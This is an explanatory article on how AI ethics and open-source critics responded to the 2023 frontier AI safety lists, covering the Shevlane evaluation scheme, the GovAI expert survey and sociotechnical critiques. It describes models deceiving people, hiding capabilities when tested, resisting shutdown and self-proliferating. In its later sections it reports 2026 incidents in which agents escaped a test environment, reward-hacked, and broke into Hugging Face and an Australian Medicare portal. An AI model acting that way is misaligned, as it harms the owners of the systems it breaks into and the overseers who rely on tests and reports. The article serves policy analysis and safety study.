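# Objections from AI ethics and open-source communities to the 2023 best-practice lists on catastrophic AI risk

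## The 2023 lists and the people who objected to them

The 2023 best-practice lists on catastrophic AI risk are non-binding papers, pledges and government documents about what developers of the most capable AI models should do to prevent disasters. Researchers at AI companies and policy institutes wrote the earliest ones in the spring of 2023, and by November the White House, the British government and the G7 had produced their own. Most of the lists focus on tests for dangerous capabilities. AI ethics researchers, rights groups and advocates of open-source software objected to the lists for reasons that only partly overlapped.

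### What the terms mean

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, vast economic damage or loss of human control over AI. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) put the scale at roughly tens of thousands of lives lost, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage. They also included severe disruption of the political order, such as a war between states. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, unfair dismissal and the exploitation of data workers, who label and filter training material, often for low pay.

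The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines a frontier model roughly as a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Under this definition, a model stops being a frontier model when better ones arrive, even if its own capabilities haven't changed. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) instead used the term for a highly capable model that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because developers would have to follow many of the proposed practices before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. They wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have reached that point. Their proposal was openly about future models, which is part of what critics meant when they called the risks speculative.

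A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help with a cyberattack. A tester might give the model software with a known flaw and see whether it finds the flaw and writes code to exploit it. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine such capabilities, including deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (a model's ability to break out of its developer's systems and keep copies of itself running elsewhere). Under their scheme, a developer tests weaker models before a large training run, then repeats the tests during the run, before release and after release. A worrying result is a reason to delay training, withhold the model or guard it more tightly. The scheme also includes alignment evaluations, which test what a model tends to do with its capabilities.

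Most people use AI models that run on a company's servers, so the company can watch for misuse, filter answers, close accounts or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. Its developer loses those controls over copies that other people run, and a user can retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. But outside researchers can study the model without asking permission, and a small firm can build on it without depending on a larger one.

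People often loosely call such models open source. Anderljung and colleagues knowingly used the term loosely, applying it to any model that is free to download, even if its licence restricts its use. Computer scientists often reserve the term for software without such restrictions.

### The documents

The research papers came first. Thirteen of the 21 people who wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. In the same month, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, published *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 51 experts on 50 possible practices. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) followed in July, with 24 authors. Seven people worked on both that paper and *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, and one of them, Markus Anderljung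 of GovAI, also worked on the survey. The group was small and included company staff, which is relevant to the later charge that the industry was writing its own rules. However, *Frontier AI Regulation* states that being listed as an author does not imply endorsement by that person's employer, or the person's agreement with every claim in the paper.

Governments then took up similar practices. On 21 July, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the eight pledges in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The British guidance of 27 October described nine processes, six of which many leading companies had already committed to in July. On 30 October, the G7 countries issued the code of conduct in the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*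 (2023), and President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), printed in the Federal Register. Finally, Britain hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

| Date (2023) | Document | Author | Legal status | Central demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
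| May | *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | Shevlane and colleagues | Research paper | Test models for dangerous capabilities and let the results govern training, release and security |
| May | GovAI survey | Schuett and colleagues | Research paper | Companies that aim to build human-level AI should adopt most of 50 practices |
| July | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Anderljung and colleagues | Research paper proposing regulation | Safety standards, reporting to regulators and enforcement, possibly through licensing |
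| 21 July | Voluntary commitments | White House and seven companies | Voluntary pledge | Internal and external security testing before release |
| 27 October | *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* | UK Government | Guidance without legal force | Company safety policies covering nine areas, with risk thresholds set in advance |
| 30 October | Code of conduct | G7 (Hiroshima Process) | Voluntary guidance | Find, test for and reduce risks throughout a system's life |
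| 30 October | Executive Order 14110 | President Biden | Binding until 20 January 2025 | Report safety-test results for the largest models to the US government |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Diplomatic statement | Cooperate on frontier risks; developers to test for them |

Some of these are not strictly lists. The Bletchley Declaration is a statement of shared concern that contains few practices, and *Frontier AI Regulation* combines an initial set of safety standards with an argument for government intervention. One option it considers is licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model.

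Nobody had to follow the lists, but they could still influence later law. Schuett and colleagues described a simple model of how rules develop: companies try out different measures, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators write the standards into law. They hoped their survey would help best practices emerge and expected that it might also inform the later steps. On this account, critics who waited for a bill would be objecting after the main choices had been made.

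Executive Order 14110 was the quickest way for recommended practices to become legal requirements. Its reporting rules initially covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers of these models had to give the government the results of red-team tests, which are organised attempts to find a system's flaws. The order's definition of red-teaming includes the search for discriminatory outputs. Until official testing guidance was ready, however, companies had to report on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, but not on discrimination. Other parts of the order dealt at length with civil rights, privacy and workers, including collective bargaining.

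President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Its partial successor is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the new order, companies can voluntarily give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. A classified test of the model's cyber capabilities determines whether the scheme covers it. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from safety in the broad sense towards security against attack.

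The other two government texts had less force from the start. The White House fact sheet on the voluntary commitments sets no end date and no penalty for a company that breaks them. Any organisation may endorse the G7 code, and each country may apply it in its own way. The G7 governments committed in the code to develop monitoring tools, but included no sanction.

### The critics

The objections came from two communities with different aims. AI ethics researchers and rights groups want companies and public bodies to answer for what AI systems do to people now, in hiring, policing, welfare and housing. Their institutions include DAIR (the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google), the AI Now Institute and Data & Society in New York, and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. Many of these researchers take a sociotechnical approach,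 studying an AI system together with the people, institutions and incentives around it. They therefore consider a test that examines only the model incomplete, whatever its results.

This community also objected to its low standing in the field of AI safety. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that people in AI safety often treat research on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal to the field, even though that research plainly aims to prevent harm from AI. They point out that a field's borders affect how funders judge research and whom politicians consult as experts.

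Open-source advocates want to keep AI models available for anyone to study, alter and run. They include Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser; Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download; EleutherAI, a research group that trains and publishes language models; and fast.ai, a teaching and research group co-founded by Jeremy Howard. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* concedes that bad actors can abuse open models, but its signatories argue that closed models can be abused too, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Much of their case depends on marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. The NTIA, the US agency that studied open models under Biden's order, later found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, though it wanted the government to remain able to impose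 them later.

Meta and some venture investors, such as Andreessen Horowitz, took the same side. Limits on release would have hurt their business, because Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models and the investors backed start-ups that build or use open models. Even among the others, advocates and interested parties are hard to separate. Mark Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation, described Mozilla to the US Senate as both a non-profit foundation and a tech company in his written submission to the *AI Insight Forum* (2023), and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Companies on the opposite side had interests too, since several of them sell access to models whose weights they keep secret. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments more carefully.

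Three objections recur. AI ethics researchers argued that the lists put speculative catastrophes before harms that people already suffer. Critics in both communities argued that the lists favored the leading companies, which had helped to write them and could most easily afford to comply. This danger is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve its own interests over the public's. Open-source advocates argued that the lists, and especially any licensing schemes that might grow out of them, threatened the open release of models. The two communities did not fully agree on this last point, since some ethics researchers doubt that openness does much to spread power.

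The charge about priorities fits some documents better than others. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* deliberately focuses on large-scale harm. To justify that focus, Shevlane and colleagues cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The White House commitments include research on bias, discrimination and privacy. Under the G7 code, developers should consider discrimination and threats to human rights in the same round of testing as biological and nuclear weapons. On openness, the companies that signed the White House commitments agreed only that model weights should be released when the developer intends it and has considered the security risks, so Meta could sign and continue publishing its models.

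### A list and the agenda behind it

Critics can object to a list itself or to the agenda behind it, and writers on both sides often blur the two. Critics of a list say that an item is missing, that a practice would not work, or that the evidence for it is poor, and revising the list could in principle satisfy them. Critics of the agenda think that researchers, funders and ministers are focusing on the wrong problem, so adding a paragraph on bias would not resolve their objection.

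The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, had two evaluators review *Towards best practices in AGI safety*, GovAI's survey on a list of best practices. Both rated it highly, but they raised the possibility of bias in the choice of respondents and noted that agreeing with a practice in the abstract is different from carrying it out. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected to the sudden prominence of extinction as a political concern rather than to a list of practices. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on 30 May, they argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

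Howard did both within six weeks. On 10 July he published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay arguing that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power and probably fail to make anyone safer. The essay opposes a specific policy that Anderljung and colleagues had just put forward as an option, and they thank Howard for feedback in their acknowledgements. Mozilla's intervention in March 2024 was narrower still. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, answered a public consultation that Biden's order had required. They advised Congress and the White House to use great caution over any rules on publishing open models (Mozilla, 2024).

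Other critics objected to the process. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, non-profit organisations and trade unions sent Prime Minister Rishi Sunak an open letter. Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* reports the letter among the criticisms of the guest list. A government could address such a complaint by inviting different people, without changing its guidance.

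The objections need different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check whether a list omits workers' rights by reading it. Testing the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to present harms, requires evidence of how the public, the press, funders and legislators behave. A document can mention fairness often while money and parliamentary time go to other issues, and a list confined to catastrophic risk may take nothing away from work on discrimination that other people are doing under other laws.

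## "Model evaluation for extreme risks" and what tests of a model cannot see

"Model evaluation for extreme risks", published by Shevlane and colleagues in May 2023, was the fullest early account of the tests at the centre of most 2023 lists. It started from the fact that a general-purpose model picks up abilities during training that its developers neither planned nor predicted, so a company could end up with a model that is good at breaking into computers without having tried to make one. The paper recommended that developers look for such abilities deliberately and early. AI ethics researchers objected that harm depends on who uses a system, on whom and under what rules, and that a test of the model alone misses all of this.

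### How the scheme works

The scheme pairs dangerous-capability evaluations with alignment evaluations because a dangerous ability can cause harm either when a person misuses the model or when the model uses the ability harmfully without anyone intending it. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues proposed that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Releasing such a model would require very strong controls on users and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended.

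They listed nine capabilities to test for:

- **Cyber-offence:** finding flaws in software or hardware, writing code to exploit them, and operating inside a network without being noticed.
- **Deception:** telling believable lies, keeping track of what to withhold, and passing for a human.
- **Persuasion and manipulation:** changing what people believe, and getting them to do things they otherwise wouldn't.
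- **Political strategy:** the social understanding and planning needed to gain and use political influence.
- **Weapons acquisition:** getting access to existing weapons or helping to build new ones, including biological weapons.
- **Long-horizon planning:** making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them when something goes wrong.
- **AI development:** building new AI systems, or greatly speeding up the people who build them.
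- **Situational awareness:** telling apart training, testing and real use, which would allow a model to behave differently in each.
- **Self-proliferation:** breaking out of its environment, earning money, buying computing power and running many other AI systems.

Shevlane and colleagues did not mean the list to be complete. They expected the worst cases to involve several of these abilities at once, and noted that a user, a hired worker or another AI system could supply an ability the model lacked.

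Alignment evaluations test whether a model will, for example, seek power, resist shutdown, collude with other AI systems or pursue long-term goals that nobody gave it. Shevlane and colleagues thought these tests would be the harder ones to build. A model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it could actually prevent the shutdown. They therefore wanted tests in many settings, including honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave), and studies of the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

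The developer then uses the results to decide how to train and release its models. It tries to forecast what a bigger model will be able to do by testing weaker ones. If the forecast or a test during training is worrying, the developer can pause to study the problem, change the training method or settle for a smaller model. Before release, the company's staff, outside researchers and independent auditors all test the model. The developer widens access gradually as evidence of safety builds up, and tests again after any update that could increase the risk. Shevlane and colleagues also suggested testing models that a company uses only internally, because a coding assistant, for instance, could insert hidden flaws into the company's software.

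Two other parts of the scheme, security and transparency, became important later. Under the scheme's security measures, developers should isolate risky models, tightly control their access to networks and be able to disable them quickly. Transparency included a structured process for reporting worrying test results to other developers, third parties or regulators.

### What counts as extreme

Shevlane and colleagues count a risk as extreme if it would take tens of thousands of lives, do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severely disrupt the social and political order. Their examples of such disruption include war, a significant erosion of public discourse, and the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. They added that the harm should be extremely large "even relative to the scale of deployment". On a natural reading, a product that slightly harms each of a hundred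 million users would not qualify just because it has so many users.

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme of the late 2010s to recover overpaid welfare benefits, shows what this definition leaves out. Software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had declared each fortnight. Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly declared no earnings while on benefits for the other half. The average is 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so this person would appear to have hidden 1,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights. The government demanded money back unless people could prove they had not been overpaid.

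The scheme raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people, and a royal commission that reported in July 2023 heard evidence of suicides among them. The debts totalled less than two billion Australian dollars. The financial threshold of "hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion, more than a hundred times Robodebt's total. If many governments ran such schemes, the evaluations wouldn't combine their totals, because they assess one model at a time.

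The political part of the definition doesn't help much either. The Dutch tax authority, partly using an automated risk score, wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families over childcare benefits, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. But a government resigning and facing an election is a sign that the political order still works, so the case probably wouldn't count as extreme.

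Neither scandal involved a frontier model. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and the Dutch risk score was far less capable than a modern language model. The two cases are therefore not evidence that Shevlane and colleagues overlooked a harm from the models they were writing about, but they show that automation well below the threshold can harm a great many people and even bring down a government.

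Both would also fall outside the scheme because of the kind of harm involved. Shevlane and colleagues set aside risks from models that perform important tasks incompetently, for which they thought existing accuracy tests were more relevant. They also set aside structural risks, which depend especially on how a system interacts with social, political and economic forces. They called both kinds of risk important, but left them out because developers already had tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness and needed new ones for misuse and misalignment.

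An accuracy test would not have stopped Robodebt, because the software averaged incomes correctly. The fault was that officials treated an average as proof of what someone had earned in a given fortnight and made welfare recipients disprove it. To find that fault, someone would have had to examine the law, the letters and the appeals process.

### The sociotechnical objection

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson addressed this problem in *Science* in July 2023. Lazar had co-written the essay that May against making extinction a political priority, and Nelson had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They opened their article, which appears in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*, by observing that large companies were investing in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing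 products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models. Lazar and Nelson considered the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

They objected to the wider agenda and wanted a broader idea of what safety protects, but they didn't ask governments to ignore future risks. A passage in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* gives their reason, which is that advanced digital technologies, left unchecked, are "used to pursue power and profit at the ...". On this view, a powerful model that does exactly what its owner wants can still be unsafe for everyone else.

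*Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from the New York research institute Data & Society, includes a policy brief that uses this approach to argue that governments should also hire experts in the humanities and social sciences. The British taskforce had said that technical evaluations were critical and that it was recruiting technical experts "at start-up speed". A commentary from the Edinburgh Futures Institute accepted that the government needed such people but criticised how heavily the plan relied on them. A machine-learning engineer can check whether a model writes working malware, but isn't trained to notice when a benefits office has reversed the burden of proof.

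The most detailed version of the objection came from inside the industry. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, October 2023) proposed evaluating AI systems at three layers. All 13 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and two of them, Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel, had also worked on Shevlane's paper. The team borrowed from safety engineering. Engineers used to examine the parts of a machine one by one and add up the results, but they found that this fails for complex systems in which software and people interact freely, because accidents can arise from the interaction even when every part works.

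Their framework adds context at each layer:

| Layer | What evaluators study | Example: misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model, its training data and its outputs | Whether the system tends to produce false statements |
| Human interaction | People using the system for a real purpose | Whether users believe the statements, and whether the product labels them clearly |
| Systemic impact | Institutions, the economy and the environment | Whether trust in shared media falls, and whether fact-checkers can respond |

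Evaluators can work on all three layers at the same time. Under the framework, capability tests are "critical, but insufficient". They give early warning, but other evidence is needed to show whether a capability turns into harm. The framework would have suited Robodebt better than a test of the software alone. A study of human interaction might have followed a few recipients as they tried to find old payslips, and a study of systemic impact could have examined what happens when a welfare agency sends out debt demands in bulk.

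Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Studies of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. Three-quarters of the evaluations tested text, only four covered audio, and none covered video. Even where tests were plentiful, they were narrow. Of 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping, 17% dealt with bias about gender and occupation, and none of the bias tests covered traits such as disability, age, religion or social class. The collection was not exhaustive, but it suggests that tests for social bias neglected context in much the same way as tests for catastrophic risks, which makes it harder to blame that neglect on a preoccupation with catastrophe.

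The framework also divides the work. Model developers are best placed to test capabilities, and companies that build products can study how customers use them. Governments, civic groups and other outsiders are often best placed to assess the effects on society. If a best-practice list addresses only developers, a developer could follow every item and the third layer might still go unexamined.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) examined the incentives of the people who run the tests. Its researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts from model developers, testing companies, universities and civil society between January and April. They found that companies could choose which tests to run, and that outside testers struggled to get access unless they already had a relationship with a company. Developers could also train a model on the test questions. Some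 interviewees reported that results did not always change a company's decision to release a model. Sixteen interviews can't establish how often this happens, but most of these problems arise because the tests are voluntary.

The Institute still saw a role for evaluations, and it wanted regulators to have the power to scrutinise models independently and possibly to block unsafe ones. It judged current tests most workable for exploring risks to inform policy, less so for investigating a particular model or company, and least so for deciding whether a model may go on sale, which is the use a licensing system would depend on.

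A mathematical result from technical AI safety supports part of the ethics researchers' case. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT presented it in November 2023 at a Stanford workshop that Lazar helped to organise (Valenzuela and Harding 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*). Suppose that what a person values depends on several features of the world, but an AI system optimises a proxy that includes only some of them. Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang showed that, under mild assumptions, continued optimisation eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off, because the system increases the included features by reducing the omitted ones.

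Hadfield-Menell then reinterpreted the features as the concerns of different people. If the designers leave out what one group cares about, that group ends up worse off than before. So the argument that makes researchers fear misaligned AI is also a reason to consult more widely about what AI systems should optimise. Some participants questioned how well the result applies to real systems, since it assumes that the features are independent and may not hold if they aren't.

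A set of safety tests can become a proxy of this kind. If developers train a model to pass the tests, its scores improve while risks that nobody measured may grow. Weidinger and colleagues therefore recommended keeping some tests secret from developers. Shevlane and colleagues had made a similar suggestion, comparing the danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars met emissions limits only under test conditions.

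### The reply: one input among several

Shevlane and colleagues conceded much of the sociotechnical objection before anyone raised it against them. They called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and the first limitation they listed was that risk depends on how a system interacts with a complex world. They also warned that people might trust good results too much and so release a dangerous model. When Google DeepMind announced the paper, it also said that evaluations would miss some risks because these depend on social, political and economic forces outside the model.

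The two sides therefore agreed that capability tests were not enough, but disagreed about which work should come first and who should do it. Acknowledging the limits of these tests, as "Model evaluation for extreme risks" does on its twelfth page, doesn't fund studies of welfare claimants, and governments gave priority to technical tests when they set up new testing bodies.

There is also a good argument for testing the model by itself. The draft EU AI Act sorted AI systems largely by use, with stricter rules for areas such as hiring or policing. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous even in a use that looks harmless. A regulator who looked only at the setting would see a coding assistant as an ordinary office tool, but one that can plant security flaws could do serious damage wherever programmers use it.

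Others thought a wider definition of safety would blur the subject. A critic quoted by Semafor contrasted the survival of civilisation with whether an image generator shows enough women in headscarves when asked for a car mechanic. The contrast would be much less persuasive if the second example were Robodebt instead of something so mild. Still, the critic had a point about method, because testing for malware and studying unfair benefit decisions require different skills, and a single label can hide a shortage of either.

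Later writing mostly developed the case for combining the two. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that even well-run model evaluations can't by themselves reduce harm in real settings, and that the necessary expertise often lies outside AI companies. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues drew on past disasters to argue that AI developers had still not learned to treat organisational problems as engineering problems. (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They called for clearer responsibility for each safety requirement and better analysis of risk across whole organisations. Heidy Khlaaf, whose article is on the Data & Society list, connected the two kinds of risk more directly, arguing that companies that can't prevent discrimination and disinformation now are poorly prepared to control anything worse.

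Capability tests also have a technical limit. A model that breaks into a test server has shown that it can, but a negative result is weaker evidence because the testers may not have found the right way to draw the ability out. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had been in use for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance. A model that recognises a test might also hide what it can do. Shevlane and colleagues listed both problems in 2023, which makes it harder to defend any list that treats a negative result as enough for release.

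### How the word "speculative" has aged

In 2023, critics had reason to call the feared capabilities speculative, because tests of early models had produced modest results. ARC Evals, a testing group, checked GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. During its work on GPT-4, the group used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, which was much less serious than an attack on a company or a government.

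Two incidents in the summer of 2026 changed the evidence. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent (a model that carries out tasks by using software) had escaped from a sealed environment during a security test, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Some of OpenAI's most advanced models powered the agent, according to *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026). OpenAI called the incident unprecedented.

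Experts disagreed about what the incident meant. The agent had been working on a cybersecurity benchmark, and Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey rejected the idea that it had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. The agent had cheated on the task. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), discusses misalignment in training and evaluation, and reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend.

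The other incident happened earlier, on 18 June, but came to light later. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. Officials said the agent was carrying out a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). It made the server run its instructions through a public reporting page, without an account or a password. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian and other outlets, the agent reached four government systems.

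These events bear most directly on cyber-offence. Agents found and exploited weaknesses in real systems, so this capability is no longer speculative. The events also bear on the claim that a model might misuse its abilities without anyone intending it to, since no one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face or the Australian government. Woodward's objection still matters, because an agent that cuts corners on an assigned task is different from one that pursues its own goals. Shevlane and colleagues had warned about both. The Hugging Face incident is much better evidence of cutting corners than of pursuing its own goals, though the difference may not matter much to the victims of a break-in.

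The evidence for self-proliferation is partial. The definition begins with a model breaking out of its environment, which the July agent did. But it also includes earning money, buying computing power and running a large number of other systems. An escape followed by a break-in doesn't show that a model could sustain itself in this way.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (Shevlane et al., 2023) warned that evaluations could themselves cause harm, and that a badly managed test for self-proliferation could end in actual proliferation. This less noticed warning fits the events especially well. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a security test, and OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in mid-August while reviewing its earlier training and evaluation work. A scheme that treats public release as the main point of danger would not have caught either in time, although the paper's advice on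 isolation and network access applied to both.

The Medicare case also supports the ethics researchers. A capability test could have shown that the model could break into a server, but what happened next depended on people and procedures. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia, the agency responsible, read the email the next day, told the national cyber-security authorities on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government too. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister,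 Anthony Albanese, called the breach unacceptable and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

Shevlane and colleagues had recommended a structured process for reporting incidents, so they did not ignore this problem. But such a process works only if the recipient knows what to do with the report. Whether an agency can recognise an urgent warning in a general inbox is the kind of question Lazar and Nelson wanted safety researchers to ask.

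Neither incident came close to causing tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and neither bears directly on political strategy or weapons. Studies of biological misuse rely on different evidence, mostly experiments that compare what people can do with and without a model. The 2023 forecast that dangerous cyber capabilities would appear has held up, but its claim about the scale of the harm remains untested. It is also unclear whether the proposed evaluations would prevent a catastrophe. If none occurs, the tests or other safeguards may have worked, or the danger may have been smaller than the authors feared.

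## The GovAI survey of 50 practices and whose agreement it measured

In the weeks before Shevlane and colleagues published their scheme for testing models, GovAI asked experts whether AI companies should run such tests. Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed, and the other answered "I don't know". Results like this made the central practices in the 2023 lists look like settled expert opinion, but their strength as evidence depends on whom GovAI asked and what it asked them to rate.

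### The questions and the scores

Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people to rate 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as AGI labs because these companies aim to build AGI, and Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research. The response rate was 55.4%, high compared with earlier surveys of AI researchers.

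Each statement described a practice in a sentence or two. Respondents rated it from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or chose "I don't know", which didn't count towards the average. They had to answer 30 statements and could skip the other 20. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, and people answered about 45 statements on average, so they spent roughly 15 seconds on each. That is enough time to decide whether companies should test for dangerous capabilities, but hardly enough to consider who should run the tests or what should follow from a bad result.

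The average score across all 50 statements was 1.39, a little under halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". For the average practice, 85.2% of respondents agreed and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices reached 98%:

- dangerous-capability evaluations
- risk assessments before deployment
- third-party audits of models
- red teaming by outsiders
- restrictions on who can use a model and how
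- monitoring of deployed systems
- internal review of research before publication

Only one practice, notifying other labs before deploying powerful models, lacked majority support. Of the respondents, 42.1% agreed with it, most of the others were neutral or unsure, and only 13.2% disagreed.

Respondents supported some practices more strongly than others. A statement that labs should follow information security standards scored 1.5, while a similarly worded one about enterprise risk management, a method for managing risk across a whole organisation, scored 1.0. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" to the second statement, probably because many had never come across the method. The ranking of the practices is therefore somewhat informative, even if the general level of agreement is less so.

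### Whom GovAI asked

Schuett and colleagues first chose sectors, then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and added some individuals from outside those organisations. They judged expertise mainly by publications and jobs, and believed that the 92 people they invited included many of the leading experts in a small field. They acknowledged that the list was probably biased towards experts they knew and probably missed some leading experts, and that the people who replied might differ from those who didn't.

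Twenty-five respondents worked at AI labs, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society (think tanks and non-profit organisations). The paper gives the labs' share as 43.9%, but this is a percentage of the 57 answers to the question about sector, because people could choose more than one sector. Lab staff made up 49% of the 51 respondents.

Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named. Eleven of them worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic, one at Hugging Face, one at GovAI and two at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. The 33 included Toby Shevlane, lead author of "Model evaluation for extreme risks", his co-author Iason Gabriel, and Joslyn Barnhart, who co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation". Some of the support for dangerous-capability evaluations therefore came from people who were proposing them. They may well have been right, but the survey and the papers are not independent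 evidence that these tests are a good idea.

None of the 33 named respondents gave an affiliation with DAIR, the AI Now Institute, Data & Society or the Ada Lovelace Institute, or with Mozilla, EleutherAI or fast.ai. The other 18 respondents were anonymous and could include some critics, but not many. Only 12 of the named respondents listed a job at one of the labs, so around 13 of the anonymous ones were probably lab staff too, which leaves about five from elsewhere.

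The named respondents held different views, however. Gabriel also worked on Google DeepMind's sociotechnical framework, according to which capability tests are insufficient, and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has written about how developers can release models gradually. But the communities that objected to the lists had at most a small part in the survey. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's later complaint, that the boundaries of AI safety influence whom politicians consult as experts, applies directly here. Schuett and colleagues looked for people with a record in "AGI safety and governance", and a researcher who studied welfare algorithms would not have seemed an obvious choice.

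The GovAI paper recommended a broader sample for future work, with people from safety engineering, science and technology studies, human-computer interaction, aviation and nuclear power. It also recommended surveys of the public.

### What a different balance would change

Since lab staff made up almost half of the sample, a reader might suspect that they produced the result. The reported group averages were 1.54 for labs, 1.16 for academia and 1.36 for civil society. If each group had the same weight, the overall average would be

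(1.54 + 1.16 + 1.36) / 3 ≈ 1.35

compared with the reported 1.39. Leaving the labs out altogether gives 1.26, which is still above "somewhat agree". The share of lab staff hardly affects the main finding.

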